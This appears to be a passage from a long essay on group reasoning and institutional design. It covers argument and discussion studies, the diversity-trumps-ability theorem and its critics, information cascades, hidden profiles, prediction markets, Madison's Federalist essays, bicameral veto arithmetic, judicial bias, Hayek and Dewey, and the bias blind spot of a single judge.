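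In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier (2016) tested whether people judge other people's arguments more critically than their own. Participants solved logic problems and gave reasons for their answers, then evaluated reasons presented as other people's. One of these was the participant's own. Among those who did not notice, more than half rejected the argument they had made a few minutes earlier, and they did so more often when the answer was wrong.

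Groups do especially well on a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose the cards that could disprove the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right choice is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

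In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) found that 9 per cent of undergraduates working alone chose the right cards, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six. If 9 per cent of people can solve the puzzle, only 38 per cent of five-person groups and 43 per cent of six-person groups would include someone who could. Many of the successful groups must therefore have worked out the answer by talking. If groups of five had voted instead, fewer than one in a hundred would have got it right.

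The puzzle suits groups because its answer can be demonstrated. Once someone points out what a vowel behind the 7 would mean, the others can check the reasoning without having to trust the speaker. Few public decisions are like this. In *Group Judgments*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2004) quotes a review by the psychologists Daniel Gigone and Reid Hastie, who found that groups tend to do about as well as their average member when a solution is hard to demonstrate. Even if Mercier and Sperber's theory is right about how people argue, discussion may do little to settle how many jobs a closure would eliminate.

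### Does diversity beat ability?

A more ambitious argument for mixed groups comes from a theorem that the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. Page later summed it up as "diversity trumps ability". It assumes the following:

- Everyone ranks the possible solutions in the same order, with no ties.
- No problem solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver can reach the best solution from every starting point.
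- Wherever the group is, short of the best solution, at least one solver can improve on it.
- One solver is better on average than any other.
- Solvers take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can find an improvement.
- There are unlimited identical copies of each solver, and copies working together do no better than one.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* gives an example in which solutions *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. The first solver can turn *a* into *b* and *c* into *d*, the second can only turn *b* into *c*, and the third can only turn *a* into *b*. Averaged over the four starting points, the first solver scores 75 and the others about 69. But two copies of the first solver, starting from *a*, get stuck at *b*, while the first and second solvers together go from *a* through *b* and *c* to *d*.

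Hong and Page concluded that, for suitable group and pool sizes, a randomly drawn group will do better than an equally large group of the best solvers from a big random pool. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that this does little more than restate the assumptions. She imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. If 50 rolls are used to pick a random group of 50, the chance that at least one of the six is missing is less than one in a thousand. If 10,000 rolls are used to create a large pool, the best 50 in it will almost certainly all be copies of the best solver. The random group wins because it contains the other five solvers as well as the best one.

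Employers cannot hire 50 copies of one applicant, so the theorem does not help them decide whom to hire. Thompson adds that it does not define diversity.

Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, which has held up better. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated it with a loop of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100. Each of 1,320 solvers had three step lengths between 1 and 12, and moved forward by one of them whenever that led to a higher point. Over 1,000 such loops, groups of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for groups of the nine best.

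Thompson had reproduced this result in her own version but attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. Groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than a typical random group. Grim and colleagues reply that the measure was poor because it treats a solver with steps 1, 2 and 3 as completely different from one with steps 3, 1 and 2, although both can make the same moves. Groups they chose to cover as many different step lengths as possible beat the random ones.

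But Grim and colleagues also found that the "best" solvers in the original simulation were mostly lucky. Because every height was random, a solver that did well on one landscape was no more likely than the others to do well on the next. We expect an expert on lung disease, by contrast, to be useful in more than one town. When they made neighbouring heights similar, the same solvers did well repeatedly, and groups of the best solvers did slightly better than random groups. When they allowed longer steps, the random groups did better again. A town choosing between five epidemiologists and a mixed panel would need to know which of these landscapes its problem resembles, and it has no obvious way to find out.

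The political theorist Hélène Landemore (2013) used Hong and Page's results to argue that, other things being equal, a more inclusive deliberation will be smarter than one restricted to supposedly smarter people. The results don't support so strong a claim. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson draws a more modest lesson from them, that the best team need not consist of the best individuals. For example, the world's eleven best goalkeepers would not make the best football team.

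The assumption that everyone ranks solutions the same way matters most for contested value questions. If a steelworker prefers *b* to *c* and a parent prefers *c* to *b*, the steelworker will move the group from *c* to *b* and the parent will move it back. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem does not literally apply in realistic cases, but thinks this "baton-passing" can also work when people with different values bargain. They would have to look for changes that both sides can accept, such as a cleaner furnace that keeps most of the jobs.

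### Stubborn scientists

Groups can lose their variety of opinion when members learn from one another. Suppose an old treatment cures 50 per cent of patients and a new one cures 60 per cent, but nobody knows the second figure. There is a 32 per cent chance that the new treatment will cure two or fewer of its first five patients. If every doctor sees this result and goes back to the old treatment, they will never discover their mistake. A doctor who stubbornly favours the new treatment and keeps using it may gather enough evidence to correct the others.

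Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011), in *The Independence Thesis*, turned this idea into a set of proofs. In their model, scientists repeatedly choose among actions, such as treatments, and see their own results and those of their immediate colleagues. Some scientists have a favourite action, which they choose in round *n* with probability 1/*n*. Otherwise they choose whatever has worked best so far. The sum of these probabilities grows without limit, so these scientists never entirely give up on their favourites.

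Such a scientist can fail badly when she works alone. If her favourite treatment works the first time, it becomes the best one she knows, and she may never try another. But if every treatment has at least one supporter in a connected group, every treatment gets unlimited trials. The scientists pass news of the best one to their colleagues, and in the long run they all use it almost every time.

The reverse can also happen. A scientist working alone who tries a random treatment with probability 1/*n* on her *n*th trial, and otherwise uses the best so far, will eventually settle on the best treatment. A seemingly reasonable rule would have her experiment less when she can see more of other people's results. In one of the paper's examples, having two colleagues lowers the probability to 1/*n*³, so she can expect to make only about 1.2 random trials in an endless career. If her colleagues follow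 the same rule, all three may settle on a worse treatment and stay with it.

Individual and group rationality can therefore diverge, but the proofs concern what happens given unlimited time, and a town has limited time to decide about its steelworks. The stubborn scientists also report their results honestly and change their usual practice when a rival does better, so a consultant who hides unfavourable data would not help the group in this way. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also prove that if every member uses a method that succeeds whatever others in the network do, the group succeeds too.

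In *Mandevillian intelligence*, Smart (2017) uses the title term for cases where individual failings help a group to think. The term refers to Bernard Mandeville, the satirist who argued in the early eighteenth century that private vices could make a society prosperous. Smart claims only that failings sometimes help, and he attributes this to some of them slowing the spread of information. He describes an experiment by Mason and colleagues (2008) in which people searched for the number between 0 and 100 with the highest score, seeing their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. Groups did best with fast-spreading results when scores rose to a single peak, but when a narrow, high peak stood among lower ones, they did best if people saw only the results of those nearest to them, because fewer people rushed to the first good number anyone found.

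Moderate confirmation bias may also improve a group's learning by slowing it down. It did so in computer models described in *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning* (Gabriel and O'Connor, 2026), but in related models confirmation bias divided people into lasting camps. The benefit of slow communication may also be rare. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) finds it only in a small range of cases where learning is especially difficult.

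Smart cites a 1992 article in which Solomon argued that geologists' bias and refusal to change their minds helped science during the revolution over continental drift. Bang and Frith (2017), in *Making better decisions in groups*, use the same episode as a warning, because geologists committed to an older theory rejected drift for 40 years. Both views could be right, if a few stubborn supporters stopped the theory from being abandoned while many stubborn opponents delayed its acceptance. The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that even values that push scientists towards predetermined conclusions can make a scientific community more reliable. But this is plausible only if the values push different scientists towards different conclusions.

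### How discussion fails

*Mandevillian vices* is about traits that benefit the person who has them, or that people admire, but that damage their group. Deferring to other people's evidence can be one of them.

Suppose experts speak in turn about whether closing a plant would improve health, and each has private evidence that points the right way 70 per cent of the time. The first expert follows her own evidence. If the second agrees with her, the third should agree too, even if his own evidence points the other way, because their two pieces of evidence outweigh his one. His agreement therefore gives the fourth expert no new information, and she should follow as well. Economists call this an information cascade. If the first two experts disagree, the process starts again with the next two. The group reaches the wrong answer about 15 per cent of the time, even if it has a thousand members.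 A secret vote among a hundred such experts with independent evidence would almost never be wrong.

An expert who reports her own evidence, whatever earlier speakers said, helps everyone who speaks after her, though she may look irrational. In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) doubt that members' irrationality is often the reason real groups succeed. They argue that cascades are better understood as people cooperating to find the truth.

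Groups can also fail because their members never mention useful facts. Suppose a doctor, an engineer and a union official must choose between fitting filters to an old furnace and building an electric one. Five equally important facts are relevant to the choice.

| Fact | Who knows it |
|---|---|
| Filters cost less | All three |
| Filters are quicker to install | All three |
| The electric furnace would remove more fine dust | The doctor |
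| The electric furnace would break down less often | The engineer |
| The electric furnace would keep more jobs | The union official |

Each of them knows two facts in favour of filters and one in favour of the electric furnace, so they would vote three to nil for filters. Together they know three facts for the furnace and two for filters. A vote cannot correct this mistake because it counts only their conclusions.

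Discussion could correct the group's initial preference for filters, but probably won't. If each person has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three comes up 87.5 per cent of the time, and a fact known to one comes up half the time. The three facts for the electric furnace are each known to only one member, so all three come up in just one discussion in eight. If only two come up, one member switches to the furnace and the other two see the options as equal. Confirmation bias makes this worse, because all three members look for reasons to support filters. People who argue only for their own side find evidence for both options only if each option has a supporter at the start.

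Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) reviewed such experiments in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. They found that groups were eight times less likely to find the best option when information about its advantages was scattered among members than when every member had all the information.

People may also keep quiet because they fear disapproval. Sunstein cites a US Senate committee's 2004 report on the false belief that Iraq had active weapons programmes. The committee accused the CIA of groupthink, including pressure to conform and to withhold criticism. The agency had formal ways to challenge its assumptions, such as "red teams" that argue the opposite case, but did not use them. Investigators of the Columbia space shuttle accident similarly found that dissenting opinions had trouble moving up NASA's hierarchy. Both inquiries began because something had gone wrong,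 so they cannot show how often silence leads to a bad decision.

Discussion can push a group further in the direction its members already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation. Sunstein reports that American federal judges vote more ideologically when they sit only with colleagues appointed by presidents of the same party.

It can be reasonable to hold a more extreme view after a discussion. Suppose five people each know two arguments for closing a plant and one against. If all 15 arguments are different, each person ends the meeting with ten for and five against, and has good reason to be more confident. But if the ten arguments in favour all come from one campaign leaflet, they have learned much less from the meeting than they think.

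### Seeing what others think

People can influence one another without any discussion. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, factual questions about Switzerland. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some saw the others' estimates or the average. Those students' estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's average did not become more accurate.

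Discussion can narrow a group's range of opinion without making its average more accurate. Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people guess 100, 140 and 150, an average of 130. If each moves halfway to the average, the guesses become 115, 135 and 140. The average is still 130, but the right answer now lies outside the group's range. A minister who used the range of expert opinion to judge which answers were plausible would wrongly exclude the right one.

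Now suppose the person who guessed 100 is sure of that guess and doesn't change it. The guesses become 100, 135 and 140, and the average improves to 125. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found this pattern in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. When everyone in a network had the same number of neighbours, groups became more accurate after members saw one another's estimates, because people who were nearly right changed their answers less. When one central person influenced everyone, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate. As with betting, influence improves the result only if people who are right change their views less than people who are wrong.

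Talking can also make people less open to outside advice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes a study by Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller in which 252 people, working alone or in pairs, estimated figures on topics such as American geography. The pairs were slightly more accurate at first, but they were also more confident and gave less weight to other people's estimates. After everyone had a chance to revise, the pairs were no longer more accurate than the individuals.

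### Sunstein's case for markets

Sunstein concludes that institutions rely too much on deliberation and should make more use of prediction markets, which he calls information markets. He argues that someone who raises an awkward fact in a meeting risks disapproval while the whole group shares the benefit, whereas a trader who acts on the same fact keeps the profit and doesn't have to explain the trade. He also argues that markets tend to correct individual errors, while deliberation tends to amplify them.

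The trading experiments support that last claim less strongly than he hoped, and a market might not help the panel choosing a furnace. If its members bet on which option would work better, all three would begin by backing filters. The price would move towards the electric furnace only if they noticed that nobody was betting on filters as heavily as the shared facts justified, and guessed why. It would be quicker for a chair to ask each member for a fact that the others might not know.

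Sunstein wants to repair deliberation rather than abolish it. He suggests having members write down their views anonymously before they talk, giving some of them particular roles, and rewarding people for disclosing what they know. Writing views down first would stop the cascade in the example above, because every expert would report her own evidence before hearing anyone else's.

Defenders of deliberation also have evidence that it often works without such repairs. Bang and Frith report that open discussion in small groups, without time pressure, has proved an excellent way to use what members know. People learn how far to trust an opinion by hearing the argument for it, and a good argument generally sways them more than confidence does. Discussion may work best combined with averaging. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, Navajas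 and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, first alone and then in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the initial individual answers. The groups had not heard one another, so some of their errors could still cancel out.

Sunstein mostly considers questions with demonstrably correct answers, but he argues that groups which fail on simple facts will probably also fail on disputed values. That may be so, but it is not an argument for using markets instead. No later event could show which trader was right about how much a job is worth, so nobody would know whom to pay.

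## Legislatures and divided powers

One chamber of a parliament can block another's bill even if nobody will ever know whether the bill was good, whereas a prediction market needs an outcome that shows who was right. Institutional checks also differ from aggregation in their aim. Their designers assume that officials will favour themselves and their friends, so they give officials with rival interests the power to stop one another.

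The best-known defence of this approach is in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the proposed American constitution. James Madison, later the fourth US president, wrote the two most relevant essays.

### Madison on faction

In *The Federalist 10*, Madison (1787) defined a faction as a majority or minority of citizens whose common passion or interest conflicts with other people's rights or the community's lasting interests. His argument has six premises.

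1. Free people will always form factions, because their reason is fallible, self-love colours their opinions, and they own different amounts and kinds of property.
2. To remove the causes of faction, a government would have to abolish liberty, which would be worse than faction, or give everyone the same opinions and interests, which is impossible.
3. Legislators belong to factions too, so they are often judges in their own cause.
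4. Wise leaders cannot be the remedy, because a country will not always have them.
5. Voting defeats a minority faction, but it lets a majority faction oppress everyone else.
6. In a large republic a majority faction is less likely to form, because there are more interests, and less able to act, because its members are scattered.

Madison concluded that a large republic with elected representatives is safer than a small one, and much safer than a direct democracy. He illustrated his third premise with a law on private debts, which sets creditors against debtors and is decided by whichever group has more votes. With taxes, the majority saves every shilling it shifts onto the minority.

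He also hoped that representatives would be wiser than the people who elected them, but he admitted that schemers might instead win office and betray their voters. His main protection was the number of competing interests.

Some arithmetic shows when this protection works. Suppose a republic's interests are equal in size, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of gaining from an unjust scheme and so backing it. A majority will back the scheme 22 per cent of the time in a small state with three interests, but only 5 per cent of the time in a union with 15. This is Condorcet's jury theorem applied to motives instead of opinions, and here too a larger number makes the result worse once each chance of going wrong exceeds 50 per cent. If a common passion raises each interest's chance of backing the scheme to 60 per cent, the scheme wins 65 per cent of the time in the small state and 79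 per cent of the time in the union.

Madison's remedy works only against temptations that most interests do not share, and it protects only people whose interests count in the vote. The first American census, in 1790, recorded nearly 700,000 enslaved people, about 18 per cent of the population, and the rivalry between farmers, merchants and manufacturers did very little for them.

### Ambition against ambition

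In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison asked how to stop one branch of government from taking over the others. He thought each branch needed a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others and not depend on the other branches for pay. He made a partial exception for judges, because they need special qualifications and their permanent tenure soon frees them from loyalty to whoever appointed them.

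Besides independence, each branch needs the legal power to resist the others, and its members need a personal motive to use that power. Madison expected politicians to defend the powers of their office because their own importance depended on those powers. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He thought this rivalry would make up for "the defect of better motives".

The legislature is the strongest branch in a republic, so Madison wanted to divide it into two chambers with different methods of election and as little connection as possible. He was less sure about giving the executive an absolute veto, because a president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. State governments would also check the national one.

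Madison considered another way to protect minorities: creating a power independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler. He called this a precarious security, because the ruler might take the side of an unjust majority or turn against both sides. Unlike Hayek's objection to a single judge, this one does not depend on what the judge knows, since a ruler who knew every fact about Taranto could still prefer the steelmaker.

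Posner and Vermeule (2013), in *Inside or Outside the System?*, describe an "inside/outside fallacy" in legal theory, in which a writer assumes that politicians pursue power but trusts courts to restrain them for the common good. They remark that the two views are consistent only if judges lack ordinary human ambition.

Even in a system full of checks, somebody must make the final decision. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the maxim that nobody should judge their own case a misleading half-truth, because public law often makes institutions the judges of their own powers. For example, when a supreme court rules on the extent of its own authority, no higher court can review the ruling.

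### What a second chamber stops

Suppose each chamber of a parliament passes 80 per cent of the good bills it considers and 30 per cent of the bad ones, where "good" means good by a standard everyone accepts. If the chambers judge independently and a bill must pass both, 64 per cent of good bills pass (0.8 × 0.8) and 9 per cent of bad ones (0.3 × 0.3). If the chambers always agree, the second adds only delay.

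| What a bill needs | Good bills that pass | Bad bills that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One chamber | 80% | 30% |
| Both of two independent chambers | 64% | 9% |
| Both of two chambers that always agree | 80% | 30% |
| Either of two independent chambers | 96% | 51% |
| Any two of three independent chambers | 90% | 22% |

Aggregation, shown in the last row, reduces both kinds of error, whereas a veto stops more bad bills but also blocks more good ones. With two chambers, 36 per cent of good bills fail, compared with 20 per cent with one.

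Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how many of the bills are good. If 50 out of 100 are good, a second independent chamber stops about ten more bad bills and eight more good ones, so it is worth having if a bad law does at least three quarters as much harm as a good law does good. If 90 are good, it stops about two more bad bills and 14 more good ones, so a bad law would have to do about seven times as much harm as a good law does good.

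Vetoes protect whatever the law already allows, although their defenders usually describe them as protecting rights. A bill to repeal a bad law has to get past the same vetoes as any other bill, and it may never pass if one chamber represents people who benefit from an existing wrong. The US House of Representatives passed bills against lynching in 1922, 1937 and 1940, but the Senate passed none of them. Lynching did not become a federal crime until 2022.

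### The price of wider agreement

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, the American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock (1962) ask how many people a constitution should require to agree before a group can act. They compare two costs for an individual citizen. External costs are the harm she expects from other people's decisions. These fall as more people must agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because she can then refuse anything that would hurt her. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise as more people must agree, and very steeply near unanimity, when each person can hold out for most of the gains. The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost.

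One of their examples is a town that uses property tax to repair a road whenever any resident asks. Suppose the town has 1,000 households, and repairing the road outside a house costs €10,000 but is worth only €6,000 to the people who live there. A household that orders a repair pays only €10 of its cost, so every household orders one, and each pays €10,000 in total for something worth €6,000.

Majority rule does not solve the problem. A bare majority of 501 households can vote to fund only their own repairs. Every household in the town then pays €5,010, so those 501 gain €990 each and the other 499 get nothing for their money. The scheme would lose the majority money only if it had to include more than 600 households, since each would then owe more than its repair is worth. A two-thirds rule would prevent such schemes, but would also make it harder to agree on repairs that were worth the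 money.

Buchanan and Tullock therefore expect people to want different rules for different decisions. A sensible citizen might insist on something close to unanimity for changes to property rights, which could ruin someone, but accept much less agreement for fire safety or mosquito control. In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they concede that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if only decision costs count. The objection to it is that a dictator may impose external costs.

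Buchanan and Tullock's zero for unanimity counts only harm from the group's own actions. They mention a factory whose chimney dirties the neighbours' laundry. If the town can act only when everyone agrees, the factory owner can veto any limit on his smoke. Buchanan and Tullock saw this and wrote that complete protection would need unanimity for private decisions as well as public ones, but no town works that way. In practice, requiring wide agreement for public action favours people who like things as they are, and in Taranto that would have included the steelmaker.

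Two chambers can widen the agreement needed for a law without requiring a larger majority in either. *The Bicameral Legislature*, also from their book, describes nine voters, three each from labour, property and trade. In the first chamber, each interest elects one member. In the second, members represent three districts, each containing one voter from every interest. If labour and property unite against trade, they control the first chamber. To control the second, they need two members elected by the same alliance. If a trade voter helped elect either of those members, only bills that benefit all three interests can pass.

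Buchanan and Tullock also consider a larger case with 39,601 voters in 199 districts of 199. To control a single chamber, a coalition needs 100 voters in each of 100 districts, or 10,000 people, about a quarter of the total. If the second chamber's districts cut completely across the first's, the coalition also needs 10,000 voters to control that chamber. About 2,500 people will be in both groups by chance, so passing a law takes the support of about 17,500 voters, or 44 per cent.

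That is a large improvement, though it is still less than half of the voters. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledge that no real legislature has chambers this different. Where both chambers represent people in the same way, they see "little excuse" for the second. Italy comes close, since its two chambers have equal powers and the same adults have elected both since 2021. Grofman, Brunell and Feld (2012) add that when some voters care much more than others about an issue, vote trading between chambers can make it more likely that a minority controls policy.

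### How second chambers perform

About a third of the world's countries have a legislature with two chambers. *Bicameralism*, a review by the economist Cecilia Testa, reports mixed results from research on them. It cites a 2001 study by Heller, which found that budget deficits tended to be smaller where the two chambers diverged more. Rival parties may be unwilling to approve spending or tax cuts that would help each other at the next election. Other studies find that countries change their taxes, budgets and labour laws more slowly when they have more veto players, meaning people or bodies whose consent a new law needs. These studies count every kind of veto player, so they are only indirect evidence about second chambers.

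All of this evidence consists of correlations across countries that chose their constitutions for their own reasons. It also does little to show whether decisions were better, since a smaller deficit is a mistake in some years and a tax law that rarely changes may be good or bad.

A second chamber should make new laws harder to buy, because a lobby must win over both chambers to pass one, though it needs only one chamber to block a law. Testa's comparison of countries found that having two chambers did less to reduce corruption when the chambers were far apart ideologically. Time pressure can also help lobbies, because legislators who need to get a bill through both chambers before the session ends are in a weaker position to refuse a lobby's demands.

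Testa describes a model by Iaryczower and colleagues (2013) that combines a check with aggregation. In the model, each legislator has some private evidence about whether a bill is well designed. Members of the second chamber learn from the size of the majority in the first, and they approve only bills that won by a wide enough margin, because a bill that passed narrowly is probably flawed. This inference makes sense only if members of the first chamber voted on their own evidence. If they followed their party leaders, the margin reflects how many seats the party has.

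### Biased parts and the whole

A system is not necessarily biased just because all its members are politically biased. In *System Effects and the Constitution*, Vermeule (2009) calls it a fallacy to assume that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole, and gives the example of assuming that a court's rulings are politically biased because its judges are. If the judges lean equally strongly in both directions, their rulings may be balanced on average.

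Vermeule concludes that when several parts of a constitution fall short of the ideal, fixing one of them can make the whole worse, because its fault may have been offsetting another. If a minister favours the steelworks and a court favours the residents to the same degree, a reform that made the court neutral would leave nothing to offset the minister's bias.

*Does Political Bias in the Judiciary Matter?* (Posner 2008) applies similar reasoning to courts that review statutes. It assumes that judges decide entirely according to party. Suppose the majority party can choose between two bills. The selfish bill gives its own supporters $60 million and costs everyone else $80 million. The fair bill gives its supporters $40 million and everyone else $20 million. Without courts, the party passes the selfish bill. But if each party has appointed half the judges, and one of them will hear the case,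 the selfish bill has only an even chance of surviving, so it is worth $30 million to the majority on average. Judges from both parties will uphold the fair bill, which is worth $40 million, so the majority passes that one, even though none of the legislators or judges is impartial.

The result depends on the parties taking turns in power. A party that has held office for decades will have appointed nearly all the judges, and they will uphold the selfish bill. Posner also accepts that biased review makes legislative bargaining harder and so blocks some laws that would have done good.

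Many studies have found political bias among American judges, and some scholars have proposed that every three-judge appeal panel should include both parties. The judge in the minority can be outvoted, but may still moderate the other two. This fits Sunstein's finding that judges vote more ideologically when all their colleagues are from the same party. Posner doubts that the studies justify large reforms, because they do not show how big the problem is. People usually settle a dispute when the law is clear, so the cases that reach court are unusually hard or controversial, and judges who divide by party over them might agree about nearly everything else.

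Biases can also compound each other. Gould and Pozen (2022) describe constitutional rules that systematically favour one side over time, and argue that these rules and party polarisation can make each other worse. An offsetting bias elsewhere might help, but nothing guarantees one.

Parties cause a further problem for Madison, who expected a senator's ambition to be tied to the Senate. If a senator's career depends on party leaders instead, she has little reason to resist a president from her own party. When one party controls both chambers, they may behave like the two chambers in the table that always agree. When rival parties control them, each party may block good bills to deny the other credit.

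### Many minds in parliaments and courts

So far the case for legislatures has been that they can be restrained. Some writers also argue that legislatures may sometimes know more than courts because they take account of more people's judgements. Ferejohn (2010) discusses these "many-minds" arguments.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has made the most influential case for large assemblies. He argues that people disagree in good faith about justice and rights, so laws should come from a body large and varied enough to include the main points of view. He revives Aristotle's suggestion that many ordinary people who combine what they know can judge better than a few excellent ones. He also points out that supreme court judges settle their own disagreements by majority vote, with far fewer voters. His argument against letting courts strike down laws assumes that the legislature works reasonably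 well and that most citizens take rights seriously, both of which an excluded minority may have good reason to doubt.

Party discipline weakens the claim about knowledge. By the formula for correlated errors, 400 legislators whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are together about as accurate as two whose errors are independent. Their speeches and committee hearings may still bring out facts that two people would miss, but the extra votes add little.

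Vermeule (2008) argues in *The Hayek Fallacy* that Hayek, who might seem to support the many-minds argument, made the wrong comparison. Hayek compared the knowledge of everyone in a market with that of a single planner, but modern laws come from hundreds of legislators with thousands of staff, who hear from agencies, interest groups and the public. The relevant comparison is between two ways of using many minds, and Hayek's 1945 essay does not show which is better.

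The economist Steve Horwitz replied, in a comment on Vermeule's article, that Hayek's later work does compare institutions in this way, and that experts and staff cannot supply tacit knowledge or knowledge of time and place. This is a reasonable defence of using markets to allocate tin, but it is less convincing for a law on furnace dust, because dust has no market price and a parliamentary committee could at least call a furnace hand as a witness. Vermeule's objection also does not rule out one use of Hayek's argument. He allows that comparing one mind with many may be relevant to choosing between a judge and a jury, and the comparison is relevant for the same reason to any proposal to let a single judge decide for everyone.

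Hayek had little faith in legislatures. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, published in the 1970s, he preferred law that develops from judges' decisions in particular cases, and he thought a majority with unlimited power would win support by granting favours to one group after another. Shearmur (2020) notes that Hayek still wanted a legislature to correct the law when a line of precedents went wrong, and that such correction relies on expert knowledge.

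Hayek's model constitution divides the work between two assemblies. One, elected on party lines, would run the government. The other would make only general rules that apply to everyone. Its members would serve a single 15-year term, from age 45 to 60, and people would vote in its elections only once, in the year they turned 45. A special court would settle disputes between the assemblies. Members who can't stand again have less reason to sell favours, but they have less reason to notice when a law is failing. Since they would all be between 45 and 60, they might well share some biases about pensions or schools.

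Law made by judges has faults of its own. Judges tend to have similar training, and they see only the disputes that somebody can afford to bring. Man Without Qualities' *Vermeule's Hayek* (2008), a blog post, quotes Vermeule's warning that judges may follow a precedent in the hope that earlier judges thought it through, when those judges were following somebody else. This is an information cascade spread over decades, and a rule that 50 courts have applied may have received less thought than one judge would have given it if she had known she was deciding alone. The post replies that Hayek never called tradition infallible, only too complex for anyone to replace by central design. That is a reason to change old rules cautiously, but it doesn't show that judges should make the changes.

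### Laws as experiments

Elizabeth Anderson thinks democracies do best at finding and correcting their mistakes. She compares Condorcet's theorem and Hong and Page's theorem with the ideas of the American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952), and prefers Dewey's because they explain three features of democracy together: the variety of people who take part, the combination of discussion with voting, and feedback. On this view a law is an experiment, and officials learn how it is going from elections, protests and a free press. Dewey compared a citizen to the wearer of a shoe, who knows best where it pinches even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it.

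Feedback from voters and journalists can work better than a second chamber's veto. A single chamber with the pass rates used earlier will pass 40 of 50 good bills and 15 of 50 bad ones. If voters and journalists then get 80 per cent of the bad laws and 10 per cent of the good ones repealed, 36 good laws and three bad ones remain. Two independent chambers without repeals would leave 32 good laws and four or five bad ones.

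Some opponents of the American constitution wanted a single chamber so that voters would know whom to blame. *Means as Ends* quotes one of them, who wrote as "Centinel" and argued that under a single chamber people with a grievance "cannot mistake the authors" and will throw them out at the next election. With two chambers, *Means as Ends* explains, each can blame the other.

But repeal comes only after a bad law has done some harm, while a veto can prevent harm that nobody could undo. Repeal also depends on voters seeing the harm and tracing it to the law, which is fairly easy when a tax doubles but hard when dust causes illness 20 years later. In an election, each voter has one vote to judge hundreds of laws, and the voters Caplan describes may blame the wrong law.

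Feedback also fails if the people harmed cannot say so. Anderson's example is community forestry groups in South Asia, which manage local woodland and have often excluded women. Women there gather much of the firewood and fodder, so they know things about the forest that the men making the rules may not. Anderson argues that excluding them made the groups worse at solving problems.

Her example also exposes a weakness in Dewey's standard. He judged a decision by whether people were satisfied with its practical results after reflection, not by whether it matched some independent truth. The men who ran the forestry groups may have been satisfied with the results of their decisions, so those decisions could have met his standard.

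## The case for a single well-chosen judge

Voters can take decades to notice the harm a bad law does, and they won't repeal it until they do. A single judge might learn sooner if she wrote down what she expected from each decision and then checked what happened. If she is also skilled, asks many people what they know, and changes her mind when they have the better argument, she could judge more accurately than a crowd with a large shared bias, as in the hospital forecasts example, even if she is somewhat biased herself.

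Consulting widely also answers part of Hayek's objection, since the union representative in Genoa could tell the judge how much steel his plant needs. She would still lack know-how that people cannot put into words, and facts nobody has discovered yet.

A single judge can also keep a set of decisions consistent, which majority votes may fail to do. Suppose three councillors are deciding whether to build a cleaner furnace. One wants to build it and raise taxes, another wants to build it and cut services, and the third wants none of these. Each councillor's plan is consistent. But the council votes two to one for the furnace, two to one against higher taxes and two to one against cuts, so it has ordered a furnace it cannot pay for.

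### Seeing one's own bias

A judge who works alone must notice her own bias or let somebody else point it out. In *The bias blind spot* (2002), Pronin, Lin and Ross found that people rated themselves less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. In their last study, participants saw bias in a peer's self-serving explanation of a test result but not in their own similar explanations.

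Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, gives two main causes of this blind spot, besides the wish to think well of oneself. People search their own thoughts for signs of bias, although bias tends to work unconsciously. They also believe that they see things as they are, and conclude that anyone who disagrees must be biased. So a judge who looks for bias in her own thoughts and finds none has learned little about whether she is biased, however honest she is.

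Debiasing training helps a little. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues found 54 randomised trials of such training in education, with 10,941 participants. In the 41 studies that measured how often people showed biases, training reduced bias by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which means the average trained person does better than about 60 per cent of untrained people.

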